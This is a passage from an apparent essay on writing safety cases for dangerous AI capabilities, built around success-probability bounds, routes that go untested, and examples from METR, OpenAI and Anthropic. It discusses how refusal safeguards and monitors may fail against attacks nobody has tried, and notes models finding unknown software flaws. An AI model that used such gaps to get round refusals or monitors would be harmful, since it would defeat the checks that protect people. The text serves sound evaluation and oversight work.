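| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest and far outside the lowest figure's interval. That interval accounts for chance variation under one scoring rule, but not for the choice of rule. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement, and the highest is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

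For a dangerous capability, none of the three rules is right in every case. A solution that exploits a fault in the scoring may have no equivalent outside the test, so counting it as a success can make the model look more dangerous than it is. But an attacker has no reason to follow the test's rules. If a disallowed method would also work against a real target, it belongs in *p*, and counting it as a failure wrongly leaves it out. Milestone grading has the same problem when it rejects valid solutions that skip a step. Discarding the attempts can remove the hardest tasks from the data, as it did for METR.

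Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 10 succeed as intended, 30 succeed by disallowed methods and 60 fail. The success rate is 10% if the disallowed solutions count as failures, 14% if the evaluator discards them, and 40% if they count as successes. If reviewers find that 12 of the 30 would have worked outside the test, the relevant rate is 22%. Reviewing the solutions takes more work than applying one of these rules, and reviewers can assess only the disallowed solutions that somebody notices.

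Some unforeseen solutions are clearly relevant. OpenAI tested its model Astra by asking it to build attacks on recently disclosed software flaws, and the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. An evaluator who rejected that solution for going beyond the assigned flaws would have discarded strong evidence of a dangerous ability.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's risk policy. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may be reasonable, but it is not an upper bound from the time-horizon test. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR states that this did not change its conclusions.

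### Scores that keep rising with spending

Every test also sets a budget, and some strategies need more than the budget allows. In a July 2026 note on ways to measure agents' abilities, METR explains that a score at a fixed budget is enough if scores soon level off as the budget grows, but is less informative if they keep rising. Evaluators often report the score at the plateau instead, but some tasks may have no plateau. The note quotes an example from Kapoor and colleagues, in which a program-writing system called AlphaCode solved close to 0% of its problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

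More tries are a longer campaign, and the formula for repeated attempts already covers them if the attempts are independent. A larger budget for *each* attempt changes *p* itself. Write *p*(*x*) for the success probability when an attempt costs *x* dollars. An attacker with *B* dollars can afford *B*/*x* attempts and can expect

(*B*/*x*) × *p*(*x*)

successes. If *p*(*x*) grows more slowly than *x*, many cheap attempts are the better plan. If it grows faster, a few expensive attempts are better, and a test of cheap attempts understates the danger.

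For example, suppose *p* is 1 in a million at $10 per attempt and grows as *x*^1.5. An attacker with $1 million can make 100,000 attempts and expect 0.1 successes. At $1,000 per attempt, *p* is 1 in 1,000, so the same $1 million pays for 1,000 attempts, with one expected success. The exponent, 1.5 here, is one of the measures that METR's note describes for scores that don't level off. Evaluators can estimate it by testing at several budgets, but the note warns that scores and spending may have no consistent relationship. A route that needs at least $500 per attempt would never appear in tests at $10, $30 and $100.

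According to the note, agents' scores probably level off sooner than humans' do on most tasks today, though this could change. A fixed budget is easier to defend if the evaluator has seen scores level off on similar tasks. Otherwise, the safety case should name the largest budget tested and limit its claim to that budget.

### Five ways to write the case

The safer model succeeds by each route once in a million attempts, and the limit is 5 in a million. Two thousand attempts, half with web-server hints and half with password hints, give an upper bound on *t* of about 2.1 in a million, with 95% confidence. The developer still has to decide what to do about *u*.

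The most cautious wording is "the success probability by these two routes is below 2.1 in a million", which covers only the tested routes. The evidence fully supports this claim, which is useful to someone deciding where to put safeguards. But the limit applies to *p*, so this claim doesn't show that the model meets the limit.

Alternatively, the developer can add an explicit allowance for *u*. This example leaves room for 2.9 in a million, so the case holds if untested routes make up less than about 58% of the model's successes. If the 8% from the Good–Turing example carried over to the real task, *p* would be at most about 2.3 in a million. If the share were 90%, as it was for route B, *p* could be 21 in a million. The developer must argue for a figure, which reviewers can then dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly does this in its analysis of misaligned models, where it makes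 "threat modeling is sufficient" a separate claim and lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

A developer can also keep a margin between the bound and the limit to cover later improvements. This works if an improvement multiplies the success rates of known routes by a modest factor. But a scaffold that doubled the chance of passing each of four steps would raise *p* sixteenfold, from 2.1 to 34 in a million, and no multiple of *t* covers a route whose probability goes from zero to 1 in 1,000. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin in difficulty instead, by testing the model on parts of the dangerous task and on easier versions of it. If the model fails at a much easier task, it has a margin that doesn't depend on the list of routes, provided that task is easier by every route.

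An expiry date limits how long others have to find new strategies while the claim is in force. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case for a fixed deployment window, with a reassessment before any extension. The margin can help to set the date. If better tools doubled *p* every six months, it would rise from 2.1 to 5 in a million in about seven and a half months. The doubling time is itself a forecast, so the case also needs triggers that reopen it early, such as:

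- somebody completes the dangerous task, or an easier version of it, by a route that isn't on the list;
- a new scaffold, tool or training method clearly improves the model's results on the easier tasks;
- the number of attempts, or the money spent on each, exceeds what the case assumed;
- somebody outside the developer's control obtains the model.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside auditors monitor the system continuously, and that regulators revoke approval when new evidence invalidates the safety case. An expiry date or a trigger for revoking approval offers little protection if anyone can download the model, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

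Finally, the developer can give up the inability argument and rely on safeguards. It then no longer needs to show that *p* is small, but it must ask whether untried attacks could defeat the safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get past its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards must stop the remaining 8.5%, and a refusal rate on known attacks does not bound the success rate of attacks nobody has tried. However, a monitor that watches for harmful actions may stop a strategy its designers never foresaw, and may also alert the developer to it.

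### "It is absent" and "we cannot rule it out"

Developers' documents from 2026 range from claims that a capability is absent to claims that it is present:

| Developer and model | Wording | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Does not cross two thresholds, but "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult" | Absence, with stated doubt |
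| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (July) | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | Absence |
| OpenAI, Astra (August) | "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability | The evidence does not show absence |
| OpenAI, Astra (September) | Meets the Critical threshold | Presence |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" | The tests found no sign of it |

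To show that a capability is absent, a developer needs a bound on *t* and a defensible allowance for *u*. A developer that "cannot rule out" the capability does not have them. The phrase is literally true of any untested model, so its significance depends on when a developer uses it and what the developer does next. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached this "cannot rule out" conclusion about Astra after strong results in preliminary evaluations. The company then paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its uses as an agent.

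Twenty-five days later, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. Experts had tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and the model had found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Such demonstrations can show that a capability is present without any estimate of *u*. Protections were already in place before this proof because of the earlier "cannot rule out" finding.

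Anthropic's claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability rest on judgements about what better methods could achieve. If Claude Opus 4.6 had scored below certain benchmark thresholds, Anthropic could easily have ruled out the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work, but the model had roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could automate this work with current or near-future scaffolds, but some thought it could with a sufficiently powerful one. Anthropic also committed to a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that compliance with its policy would not depend on such a subjective assessment.

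The CB-2 judgement on Claude Opus 5 has a similar weakness, because it depends on evidence that Claude Mythos 5 is the stronger model. In a 24-hour protein-design project that Anthropic describes, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts and repeatedly got stuck checking its own work. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and nothing in the other. Anthropic says it has not run these experiments at scale.

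In a very similar failure described in METR's guidelines, an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. METR considers this failure easy to correct for any particular task, and asks evaluators either to correct such failures during the test or to try a fix on practice tasks first. A user with one dangerous goal needs to correct the failure for only one task. The failed projects are therefore good evidence about Opus 5 as Anthropic ran it, but weaker evidence about what a determined user could make it do.

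### Could unknown strategies veto every case?

A developer might object that this standard is impossible to meet. Nobody can prove that no untried strategy would work, so a critic could block any inability argument by pointing out that one might, even if the model can barely write a coherent page.

One reply is that some weaknesses affect every route. A model that can't follow a ten-step plan will fail at any strategy that requires one, whether or not the red team has thought of it. Clymer and colleagues call GPT-2, an early language model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they still ask for a large margin because later scaffolds might make up for what a model lacks. This kind of inability argument limits *u* without listing routes, but it weakens as models acquire the general skills most strategies need.

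Regulators can also ask critics for evidence. Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing a "risk case", written by independent experts, alongside the developer's safety case. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the crash of an RAF Nimrod. These experts could point to unexpected successes on easier tasks or to large improvements found by later teams. If they put in as much effort as the developer and find only remote possibilities, that is a reason to accept a small allowance for *u*. It doesn't prove that the allowance is large enough, because users will search for much longer.

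A new model lacks the long service record that aircraft have, and attackers deliberately look for whatever the evaluators missed. These differences weaken the comparison developers may draw with aircraft, which regulators certify without ruling out every unknown fault.

The objection matters more when the limit is lower. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that some untested route succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. That possibility adds 10 in a million to the average *p*, which is twice the limit of 5 in a million. Its probability would have to be below 0.29% to fit within the allowance of 2.9 in a million. If the limit were 1 in 100, the same possibility would hardly matter. Unknown strategies therefore often defeat an inability argument that has to meet a very low limit for a capable model, but they do not defeat every inability argument. Clymer and colleagues reach a similar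 view by different reasoning, rating inability arguments as potentially strong but unlikely to work for very capable systems.

### One claim rewritten

After the usual run of 1,000 attempts with web-server hints, the developer in the two-route example might write:

> The model cannot carry out this attack in practice. Its success probability is 1.00 ± 0.03 in a million, well below the limit of 5 in a million.

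The true value is 10 in a million. If the evaluator has also made 3,000 attempts without hints, all of them failures, the developer could defend this version:

> With the scaffold and budget described here, the model's probability of completing the attack through the web server is below 1.1 in a million per attempt, with 95% confidence. The evaluators did not test other routes, such as stolen passwords. The model failed in all 3,000 attempts without hints, so its probability of success by any route is below 1 in 1,000 per attempt under the same conditions, with 95% confidence. This bound does not rule out a probability above the limit of 5 in a million. The case for release therefore relies on safeguards, which are assessed in a separate argument. This assessment expires after six months. The developer will reopen it sooner if anyone completes the attack by another route, or if a new scaffold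 clearly improves the model's results on easier versions of the task.

If someone later discovers the password route, the first version turns out to be wrong by a factor of ten. The second is still correct, and its trigger reopens the case. The evaluator can then add password hints, which would raise the estimate of *t* to about 10 in a million. That would show the developer that the model exceeds the limit, even if other routes remain untested, because *u* can only add to *p*.
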